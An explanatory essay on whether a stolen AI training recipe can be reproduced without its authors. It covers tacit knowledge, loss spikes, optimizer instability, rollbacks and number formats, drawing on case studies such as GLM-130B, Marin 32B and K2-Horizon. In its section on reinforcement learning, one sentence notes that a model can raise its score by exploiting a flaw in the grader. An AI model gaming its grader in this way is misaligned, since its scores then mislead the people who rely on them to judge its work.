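# Whether a written AI training recipe works without the engineers who wrote it

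## What a training recipe contains and what tacit knowledge is

A training recipe is the written material a developer could use to train a large AI model again: the architecture, numerical settings, data mixture, schedule, code and notes. AI companies treat most of this as a trade secret. A rival who stole it would have much of what the company spent years working out, but it is less clear whether the rival could then train a comparable model. Some of what the team knows is not in its files, because the people who trained earlier models remember how those runs went wrong. To isolate the effect of this unwritten knowledge, suppose that the rival has enough chips, electricity and money, and employs competent machine-learning engineers, none of whom worked on the stolen recipe. The rival then lacks only know-how, and the question is how much of it the documents contain.

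### How a large training run works

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, which start out random. Software cuts the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it did. Over N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

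A model that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. Pretraining, the long first stage, consists of lowering the loss.

It does so in small steps. For each step the computer takes a batch of text, calculates the loss, and then calculates the gradient: for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. The simplest way to use the gradient is

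new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. A rate that is too small wastes compute, and one that is too large overshoots and can make the loss jump, sometimes permanently. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and most optimizers are more elaborate than this one. Adam, a common choice, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that large or erratic gradients don't produce large or erratic steps. Engineers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end. A large run may repeat the step hundreds of thousands of times, over weeks or months.

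No single chip could do this in a reasonable time, so engineers split the work over thousands. They give copies of the model different slices of the batch and average the gradients, put different layers on different chips, and divide the arithmetic within a layer across chips. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so one slow or faulty chip can delay the rest or corrupt their results. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters, the optimizer's averages and the position in the data. After a failure, the team can resume from a checkpoint. If the fault is in the design or affects every saved checkpoint, they have to restart from the beginning.

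A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore add a second stage, which usually starts with training on examples of good answers and then moves to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another model that imitates people's preferences, or a program that checks whether code runs. Much of the recipe for this stage is the choice of prompts and graders. A model can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the grader, so a rising score does not prove that the answers improved.

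### Four levels of leak

"The recipe leaked" can mean very different things. The table sorts leaks into four levels, each of which includes the one above it, and uses the learning rate as the example at each level. The numbers are invented.

| Level of leak | What it holds about the learning rate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of methods | The rate rises during a warm-up and then falls | The values |
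| Full specification | A peak of 0.0002, a warm-up of 2,000 steps, a fall to a tenth of the peak | The reason for 0.0002, and any point where the code departs from the description |
| Code repository | The same value in a configuration file, the program that applies it, and a lower rate for one group of layers that the specification omits | What happened at other values |
| Run records (logs, failed experiments, internal discussion) | Five other values that the team tried, the step at which each run failed, and the argument that settled the choice | Whatever the engineers noticed or assumed and never typed |

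From the specification alone, a rival knows only that a learning rate of 0.0002 worked on the original chips with the original data. A rival with different chips or data may need a different rate, and the five failed values show how far and in which direction the rate can move before the run breaks.

Published accounts of models tend to stop well short of that fourth level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek put the compute cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and ablations, which are smaller experiments that change one choice to measure its effect. Outside analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Because that hardware was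 also used for other models, the two figures don't show how much the excluded work cost, but they suggest that the final run was a small part of the effort.

### Why insights leak easily, and what a thief needs

The RAND report is about the security of "algorithmic insights". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance its efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition includes both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes trained model weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

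They give several reasons why insights are hard to contain. Many insights are compact, and experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 thought that something as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea of today's language models, could have escaped through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many people need an insight to do their jobs, and any of them could leak it. The same insight also usually exists in several places. In their example, a training recipe exists as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads, so a thief can copy the code, steal the documents or get an employee to talk.

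An idea that can be explained in a phone call is much less than a recipe that a stranger can run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights are large, such as a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, and that large ones are harder to steal. They add that a stolen recipe has value only for an actor with "sufficient compute, data, and engineering talent to execute it", though an actor without these might sell it to someone who has them.

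The report does not measure how much talent is sufficient. It is qualitative and, by design, does not quantify the effect of any particular theft. It leaves open how many engineers a thief would need, and whether those engineers must have trained a model of that size before. The rival imagined here meets the condition on compute by assumption and has good general engineers, but it is disputed whether such engineers are enough.

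### Explicit, tacit and communal knowledge

The terms used in that dispute, explicit and tacit knowledge, come from the philosophy and sociology of science. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes definitions of both by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons designers. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy without the person who first had it. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people pass it on mainly by working together. Much of the argument about leaked recipes depends on whether the engineers' tacit knowledge simply has not been written down or cannot be.

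Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), is a cyclist who keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and who may even hold a wrong theory of it. His example nearest to engineering is a medical student, who cannot use a textbook's list of symptoms without learning to apply it at the bedside. An engineer who looks at a jagged loss curve and decides to leave the run alone may be relying on the same kind of knowledge as an experienced doctor. Polanyi allowed that study can uncover some of this knowledge, much as analyzing movement can identify the separate acts that make up a skill. He thought such analysis was always incomplete, because the learner still has to find the knack of combining the acts.

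Communal knowledge is spread over a team, so no member has all of it. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs treats individuals and teams as separate holders of tacit knowledge, each with something the others lack. On a large training run, different groups handle the data, the network between the chips, and the optimizer. Each could document its own part well, and the documents might still omit how the parts behave together if nobody was looking at that. A rival who hired one of these people would therefore get only part of the team's knowledge.

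### The laser that nobody built from paper

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied the problem in practice by tracing how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure where earlier designs had needed a partial vacuum. A Canadian defence laboratory had run the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come to Britain. The case suited him because success was easy to judge by whether the laser worked.

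Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve transfers of information he mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer period. Twice, he heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the device. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

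Small details caused some of the failures. In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins described builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the upper electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted on a metal frame, close to the electrode. Builders could also aim for precision they did not need. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be very precise, and found them impossible to make. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

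The study has weaknesses as evidence about stolen training recipes, and Collins named some himself. He did not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible, and he thought the field suited his thesis unusually well because it was so new. The papers were also incomplete on purpose, at least at first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". (In the 2021 interview, Collins remembered the published information as very good, a more favorable judgment than he gave at the time.) A thief with a company's internal files does not face such deliberate omissions. Code also copies exactly, so if the laser had been a program, the length of the wire would have been in the file.

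### Knowledge nobody wrote down and knowledge that resists writing

Collins later came to think that he had run different things together, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and it hardly matters to work done at a keyboard. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. He adds that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this sort. That weakens the laser study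 as evidence that a recipe cannot work without the people who wrote it, because the study shows only that the available papers were not enough.

Some of the knowledge missing from a stolen recipe could have been written down but wasn't, and some is hard to put into words at all. Run records help with the first kind. Even if nobody wrote down why the team abandoned a setting, the machines logged the failed run and the engineers argued about it in messages, so a patient reader can work out the reason. When an engineer acted on judgement they couldn't explain, the logs show only the resulting action, such as lowering the learning rate at step 40,000. A stranger couldn't tell from the file what the engineer saw in the curve that prompted the change, or recognise the ten similar curves the engineer had rightly ignored.

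Readers can miss knowledge even when it is written down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes an attempt to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. This is the crystal's Q, and a higher Q means slower decay. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, and nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Physicists in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two working visits from a Russian colleague. Part of what they learned was to hang the crystal on a very short thread. A diagram in the Russian literature showed a short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was only schematic. The rest of what they learned was mostly patience. Their visitor would keep making tiny changes to the set-up for days after they would have accepted the result.

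In the same episode, written records were more reliable than the expert's memory. Between the visits, the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on a crystal that the Russian had left with them as a good one. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow laboratory notebooks and found that the crystal had never been as good as he had said. With those notebooks, the team could have avoided the three weeks of work.

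Collins sorts what passed between the two groups into four kinds: things that one side concealed or had no space to print, things whose importance one side did not see, things that someone has to point to, and things that neither side knew it was doing. He found no sign in this case of a fifth kind, abilities that nobody can put into words, because the two groups already shared a scientific language. By that reasoning, a rival with competent engineers starts from a good position, although Glasgow's physicists were also competent and still needed the visits.

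### First-attempt success

Whether a recipe "works" depends on how many tries the rival gets. First-attempt success means the rival's first full-scale run comes close to the original's quality, uses about as much compute as planned, and never restarts from scratch. The rival may do small test runs beforehand and roll back to a checkpoint, provided total compute stays close to the plan. Eventual success allows any number of restarts.

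Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, judged that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a nuclear weapons programme, but would cause more early failures, raise costs and delay completion. The laser builders could fail repeatedly and learn from each failure what the papers had left out, because their equipment cost between £500 and £2,000 and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. A rival can learn the same way from small models at low cost. Restarting the final run, however, can cost millions of dollars and take weeks of cluster time, and small-scale tests don't reveal faults that appear only at full size.

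So the most useful evidence is how large training runs have gone wrong and what their engineers did about it. Some fixes are a number in a configuration file or a few lines of code, which a thief gets with the rest of the repository. Others may have been one person's decision to wait another day. For each failure, the question is whether the people who fixed it could have written the fix down.

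## Loss spikes and diverging runs

The loss in a large run falls gradually for weeks, with occasional sudden jumps that engineers call loss spikes. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but sometimes the loss stays high or keeps climbing. The run has then diverged and will not recover unless someone intervenes. Spikes and divergence can both happen without any change to the code or settings. *ZClip* (2025), which proposes a method for damping spikes, cites a 65-billion-parameter model whose developers needed 30 extra days to deal with them.

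### How a step becomes too long

The simplest case has one parameter, x, and a loss of 50x². The slope of this loss is 100x, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 100 everywhere. One step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − learning rate × 100x = (1 − 100 × learning rate) × x

At a learning rate of 0.01 the factor in brackets is 0, and x reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.019 the factor is −0.9, so x overshoots each time but ends up a little closer. At 0.03 the factor is −2. The error now doubles at every step, and after ten steps it is about a thousand times what it was. In general, gradient descent stays stable only if

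learning rate × largest curvature < 2

A real model has a curvature in every direction in which its parameters can move, and the steepest direction sets the limit.

The curvature also changes as the parameters move, so a run with a fixed learning rate can go from stable to unstable. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a small example with two parameters and a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Every pair of values whose product is 1 has zero loss, so the minima form a long curved valley, with steep walls at its far ends and the gentlest walls where both parameters equal 1. If training starts on a steep part with a learning rate of 0.95, the parameters bounce from wall to wall and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The bouncing also carries them along the valley to a flatter place, where the curvature is 2.01, just under the stability limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11, and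 the spike ends by itself. Whether spikes in large runs work the same way is an open question, according to the paper. Engineers can't easily check, because measuring curvature takes too much computation to do routinely at frontier scale, according to *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026).

Adam adds a hazard of its own. For a parameter with gradient g, where m and v are Adam's two running averages, one step is:

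m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

parameter ← parameter − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects m and v in the first steps, because both start at zero. Suppose one parameter's gradient has been 0.001 for thousands of steps, so m and √v are both 0.001 and each step equals the learning rate. Then a single gradient of 0.1 arrives. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m rises to 0.0109 but √v only to 0.0033, so the step is 3.3 times its normal length. The parameter also keeps moving the same way for several more steps while m fades. With β₂ = 0.95, √v rises to 0.022 and the same gradient produces a step of about half the normal length.

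A single configuration value can determine whether a rare large gradient damages a training run. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes MIST, a family of chemistry models whose loss spiked and never recovered. The developers' ablations suggested that lowering β₂ and moving one of the normalisation steps fixed the problem.

Adam's averages can also lag behind a deliberate change. *COPUS* (2026), which studies changing the batch size during a run, found loss spikes when the batch grew. The learning rate increased with the batch size, but v still reflected the old gradients, so the updates were too large for a few steps.

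Warm-up deals with the same weakness at the start of a run, when Adam's averages rest on very few gradients. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, started at one ten-thousandth of its peak learning rate and warmed up over 4,500 steps. When the team later changed the data mixture and discarded the averages, it warmed up again over 1,000 steps.

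### Where the trouble starts

Growth of the attention scores is one well-studied cause of unstable training. In the attention part of a model, each token has a query and a key, both lists of numbers. The model multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, or logit, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores grow very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token, and training can fail. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), by Wortsman and colleagues, reproduced both this failure and divergence of the output layer, the other problem it examined, in small models trained at unusually high learning rates.

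Query-key normalisation, which others had used to control attention scores in large models, also worked on the small ones. It rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them, so the scores can't grow merely because the weights have grown. With it, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3. A rival could therefore use small models to test fixes cheaply before a large run, at least for instabilities that somebody has already identified.

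The growth of attention weights is a more serious problem with Muon, a newer optimizer. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update stretches inputs by roughly the same amount in every direction. In *Musec*, Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) attribute loss spikes and unlimited weight growth to this equalizing. The usual response is to shrink the query and key weights whenever the attention scores pass a threshold, but they argue that this clipping is specific to one architecture and leaves other parts of the model unprotected. Their method limits only the unusually large stretches in each update, and they report that it stayed stable in settings where other versions of Muon diverged.

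The output layer's numbers can grow too. The layer gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and only the differences between these numbers affect the prediction. Adam scales each parameter's update by a different amount, which lets the average of the output numbers drift upwards. The drift would have no effect in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and rounding loses more of the small differences as the numbers get larger.

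Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, link this rounding to what they call time-bomb spikes. They compared two 404-million-parameter models that had almost the same loss for most of the run, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise steadily and never recovered. In tests on 28-million-parameter models, storing and computing the output layer less precisely made the failure happen earlier, while computing it in 32-bit numbers prevented it for the whole test.

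Engineers had a remedy before this explanation. When Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, its developers added z-loss, a small penalty that rises when the output numbers drift far from zero. Many recipes now include it. In the small models, z-loss, re-centring the output layer after each step, and using a simpler optimizer for that layer alone all prevented the delayed failure. The experiments used raised learning rates to provoke failure, and the paper says its results may not fully carry over to spikes in larger models. Even so, the results are a reason not to trust a healthy loss curve halfway through a run.

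Large gradients in the early layers are another cause of loss spikes. The gradient travels backwards through the model, and every layer can enlarge it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which passes around the layer on a shortcut. *Spike No More* (2023), by Takase and colleagues, derived an upper limit on the gradient's size and concluded from it that the parameters inside the layers should be small and the values on the shortcut large. A common way of setting the starting weights meets the first condition, and scaling up the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input) meets the second. Models that met both avoided spikes and tolerated higher learning rates. However, the MIST developers tried a published recipe for small starting weights, and their spikes continued.

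Bad batches were an early suspected cause of loss spikes, but they seem to set one off only when the model is already close to spiking. PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, its engineers went back to a checkpoint roughly 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that came just before the spike, but they found that the same batches did not cause a spike when replayed from a different checkpoint. In small models, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that skipping the offending batch and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

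Engineers limit the damage that any single batch can do. Gradient clipping measures the overall size of the gradient at each step and, if it exceeds a threshold, commonly 1.0, scales the whole gradient down to that threshold. *ZClip* adapts the threshold to recent gradients, since a fixed one may be far too loose for a particular run. The developers of the Ling models, in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), skip the update when they detect a spike and mix the skipped data into later batches. If the spike persists, they lower the learning rate for the affected step. They distinguish narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower a model's test results almost to the level of guessing. They found it hard to eliminate spikes entirely.

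### GLM-130B, Kimi K2 and Marin 32B

GLM-130B, an English and Chinese model with 130 billion parameters, shows how much failure can precede a short list of settings. Its developers, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI, had 96 servers for 60 days in 2022. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, report more than 30 failed preliminary trials at around the full size. Their number format, a 16-bit one with a narrow range, made spikes frequent, and the spikes became more frequent as training went on. (Two other open models of the period, OPT-175B and BLOOM, had similar trouble.)

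The team tried the three usual positions for layer normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size, and the test runs were unstable with all of them. A scheme called DeepNorm worked. It multiplies the shortcut by √(2 × number of layers), about 11.8 for this model's 70 layers, and divides the starting weights in parts of each layer by the same factor. Takase and colleagues justified this combination of a large shortcut and small layers mathematically a year later.

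The other fix was to cut the embedding layer's gradient to a tenth, which takes one line of code and removed most of the spikes. Zeng and colleagues tried it after noticing that training usually collapsed a few steps after the gradient jumped, and that the jump usually came from the embedding layer, where early gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere. The final run still diverged three times at a late stage, and each time the team stabilised it by shrinking the embedding gradient further.

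Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that they pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes. They used MuonClip, which is Muon with a limit on attention scores.

*QK-Clip*, a translated blog post, explains the reasoning behind the limit. The inputs to the query and key matrices are already normalised, so if the scores explode, the matrices themselves must be growing. With luck this only wastes part of the attention layer, and in worse cases the gradients spike or the run collapses. MuonClip therefore checks the largest score after every step. Kimi's announcement of the model gives the rule:

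η = min(threshold / largest score, 1)

The software then shrinks the query and key weights so that their product is multiplied by η. If the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400, η is 0.25, and halving both sets of weights brings the score back to 100. If no score exceeds the threshold, η is 1 and nothing changes. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the technical report, adds that the rule applies separately to each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). It also says the rule stopped taking effect later in the run, when the scores settled at lower values on their own.

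Someone who stole the recipe would hope to find a fix like this, because it consists of a formula and a threshold, and the run that used it at this scale was clean. But that is a single case, reported by the developers themselves, and it doesn't show how many smaller experiments they needed to choose the threshold.

The Marin 32B training run went wrong after its engineers had already succeeded with nearly the same recipe. Marin is an open project that publishes its experiments as they run. Its 32-billion-parameter model was largely an enlarged version of its 8-billion-parameter one, with the same optimizer and data mixture and a rescaled learning rate. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the team started on chips that Google could take back at any moment and moved to older, reserved ones as spare capacity ran short.

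Training was mostly stable for about 70,000 steps, though the loss spiked many more times than it had with the smaller model. According to Marin's account, when the team asked others about the spikes, some said the run was already doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The loss recovered quickly after each spike, and the team continued the run.

According to Marin's retrospective, the engineers next lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2, at step 56,400. Normal gradients in this run measured about 0.2, so the old threshold had let through gradients five times the usual size. At step 72,200 they also began clipping Adam's updates whenever an update was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. At an outside engineer's suggestion, they also skipped steps with unusually large updates. These measures made the spikes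 smaller but did not stop them. The team also accidentally turned off update clipping for several thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse.

At step 80,000 the spikes became unavoidable. The engineers rebuilt the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint, and the gradients settled for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They replaced Adam with Muon, and that run diverged as well. Finally they added query-key normalisation to the attention layers and kept the rest of the weights from step 80,000. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (roughly 300 steps), and the spikes disappeared.

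The team knew about query-key normalisation from the start but left it out because the 8-billion-parameter model and an earlier 70-billion trial had been stable without it. The retrospective attributes that decision partly to "hubris". Marin's written recipe was therefore incomplete at the new size, even for the people who wrote it, and small trial runs had not exposed the gap. The failure wasted fairly little compute. The diagnostic runs used about 0.02 trillion tokens, compared with 6.4 trillion for the finished model, and the team did not have to restart training from zero.

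### Forty deeper rollbacks

The K2-Horizon report is unusually open about loss spikes for 2026. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, with 23 billion active per token. The developers pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases and released the logs, code and data, which is close to full disclosure. They also counted spikes in every run with the same detector, which flags a step when its loss exceeds the recent median by much more than the usual fluctuation.

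| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes kept in the final run | Spikes in stretches later discarded | Deeper rollbacks | Furthest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
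| 375 billion, phase 2 | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

A deeper rollback is one that rewound the run by more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints. The four models in the upper rows were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, which set the learning rate by one rule for all sizes. The 7-billion and 32-billion models also saw identical batches in the same order, yet the 7-billion model needed 43 deeper rollbacks and the 32-billion model needed 13. The text and its order therefore did not cause the difference, and a rival who uses a recipe written for one size to train another can't assume the run will be as stable.

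A monitor handled most of the spikes without human help. It checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. If ten steps in a row all had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, it relaunched the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. Near step 199,555 of the large model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run went back to step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there.

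Engineers broke the pattern by going back to step 196,000, but more spikes soon followed. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times and got past that point only after engineers rolled it back to step 200,000. The team chose not to have the monitor guard against such loops, because an engineer can see from repeated failure at one step that the checkpoint itself is bad, and then decide how far back to go.

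The developers also looked for advance warning in the size of the gradient. They found a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, and thought it might already be part of the spike. This fits the lead of a few steps that Zeng and colleagues observed in 2022, which is enough time for a program to react but not for a person.

### What copies and what doesn't

The named fixes are easy to copy. Shrinking the embedding gradient takes one line of code, z-loss needs one coefficient, and query-key normalisation and MuonClip's limit are short pieces of published code. A rival could learn about all of them from public papers, but a stolen repository would also show which combination worked at one size. Marin's experience suggests that this is very useful, since its engineers had heard of the fix they needed and still left it out.

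Deciding when to wait, roll back or change a setting is harder to copy, although developers have put part of it into rules. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, says that its team rolled back only for wide spikes, and K2-Horizon's monitor turns such a rule into code. The monitor's thresholds, 0.97 and 1.2, may not suit another run because they are plain loss values, which depend on the data. The large model's average loss was 1.10 when its second phase began on a new mixture, so ordinary steps there would already have met the first half of the test. K2-Horizon's developers warn that the thresholds need retuning whenever the range of the loss shifts.

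Engineers must still decide how far back to roll a run, and the K2-Horizon engineers seem to have relied on trial and error as much as on insight. The deepest rollback of the large model lost 4,217 steps, under 1% of its 450,000. A rival with competent engineers could find the right depth the same way, more slowly. A wrong decision to wait can waste more training than that, and Marin's advisers looked at the same curve and disagreed about whether to wait.

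The rival is most at risk after changing part of the recipe. *COPUS* shows how a larger batch can cause spikes. A different learning-rate schedule can change when they occur. K2-V2 lowered its learning rate gradually, and the great majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. K2-Horizon's larger models held the rate at its peak, and their spikes continued much later. The developers suspect that the constant rate caused the later spikes, but they have not isolated its effect.

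Number formats can also make training unstable. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model with widely used attention software that calculates in 16-bit numbers. After 25 billion tokens of healthy training, the gradient grew a thousandfold and the loss never recovered. An otherwise identical run with 32-bit attention stayed stable. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, keeps the output of its attention layers in 32-bit numbers during training (Kimi, 2026).

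A copied recipe can easily lack a precaution that its engineers never needed. If a company computes its output layer in 32 bits and so never has this kind of loss spike, its recipe might not mention z-loss. A rival who switches that layer to 16 bits to save memory could then have a failure late in the run that appears nowhere in the stolen logs. The rival's safest course is to copy every setting, including those that look wasteful, but that is possible only with the same kind of chips and the same data.

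Published accounts probably make these problems look easier to fix than they are, since a team whose run never recovered has less reason to write about it. Still, none of the runs described here had to restart from zero once the final attempt was under way. A rival using GLM-130B's recipe could skip the 30 failed trials but might still run into the three late divergences. According to its notes, the team responded to those by turning the embedding gradient down further.

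## Rounding, number formats and silent computing errors

A configuration file usually records the number format of a training run in a single word, such as "bf16". The effect of this setting depends on the chips and software that do the arithmetic, and a rival's may differ.

### Range and precision

Computers store approximate numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more mantissa bits shrink the gaps between neighbouring numbers. The 32-bit format, FP32, is precise enough for nearly everything in training. Engineers still use shorter formats for most of the work, because halving the number of bits halves the memory and the traffic between chips, and lets a chip multiply numbers about twice as fast.

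| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |

FP16 has a narrow range. The product 300 × 300 is 90,000, which exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504, so FP16 turns it into infinity and spoils every later calculation that uses it. FP16 also rounds positive numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero. BF16, a Google design, has the range of FP32 but is much less precise. Between 256 and 512 it holds only even numbers, so it rounds 257, which FP16 stores exactly, to 256. A program that counted in BF16 by adding 1 would never get past 256.

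Storing everything in BF16 would stop a model from learning because the format is too coarse to record small updates. If a weight is 1 and an update is 0.0002, the sum rounds back to 1, because the next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078. Even thousands of such updates would leave the weight unchanged. Training software therefore does the large multiplications in a short format and keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, where small updates add up.

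### Loss scaling

Many gradients are so small that FP16 would round them to zero. Loss scaling avoids this in four steps:

1. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor S, say 65,536, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor.
2. The chips calculate the gradients in FP16. A gradient of 0.00000001, which would have vanished, is now about 0.00066.
3. The software converts the gradients to FP32 and divides them by S, and the optimizer uses the result.
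4. If any gradient came out as infinity or as "not a number" (NaN, the result of an invalid calculation), the software skips the update and lowers S, often by half. After a long stretch without trouble it raises S again.

An occasional cut in the loss scale S is routine. If S falls repeatedly, the gradients are overflowing even at small scales, so either they are growing fast or some layer produces NaN at every step, which changing S cannot fix. Once S is very small, ordinary gradients also start to round to zero. A collapsing loss scale is therefore an early sign that a run is diverging, as Meta's engineers found when they trained OPT-175B.

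*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary and that developers widely adopted the format for pretraining once Google's and Nvidia's chips supported it. A rival who moved a BF16 recipe to FP16 would have to add loss scaling.

### Why the same code gives different answers

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If every step rounds to BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips usually hold running sums in a longer format, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The order depends on the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on one kind of chip), the compiler, and the number of chips sharing the work. Averaging gradients over 8 chips, for example, groups the numbers differently from averaging over 16.

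When all of these stay fixed, results can repeat exactly. Ma, Pei and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon confirmed in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that their healthy machines all gave identical results once the compiler fixed the order of instructions. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes using exact repetition as a test at Argonne National Laboratory. After each merge of outside changes into the training code, a 50-step run has to match the earlier loss, gradient size and peak memory bit for bit. The project merged such changes 46 times in seven weeks.

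A rival who moves the code to another kind of chip can't use this test, because the results will differ even if nothing is wrong. A fair comparison is with the variation that developers already accept from random choices. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one model twice on healthy hardware, changing only the order of the training examples. The two versions scored 90.8% and 89.5% on a reading test and gave different answers to 6.7% of its questions. On a maths test they disagreed on 57% of the questions, though their scores were within two points of each other. By this standard, differences of that size between two machines are harmless.

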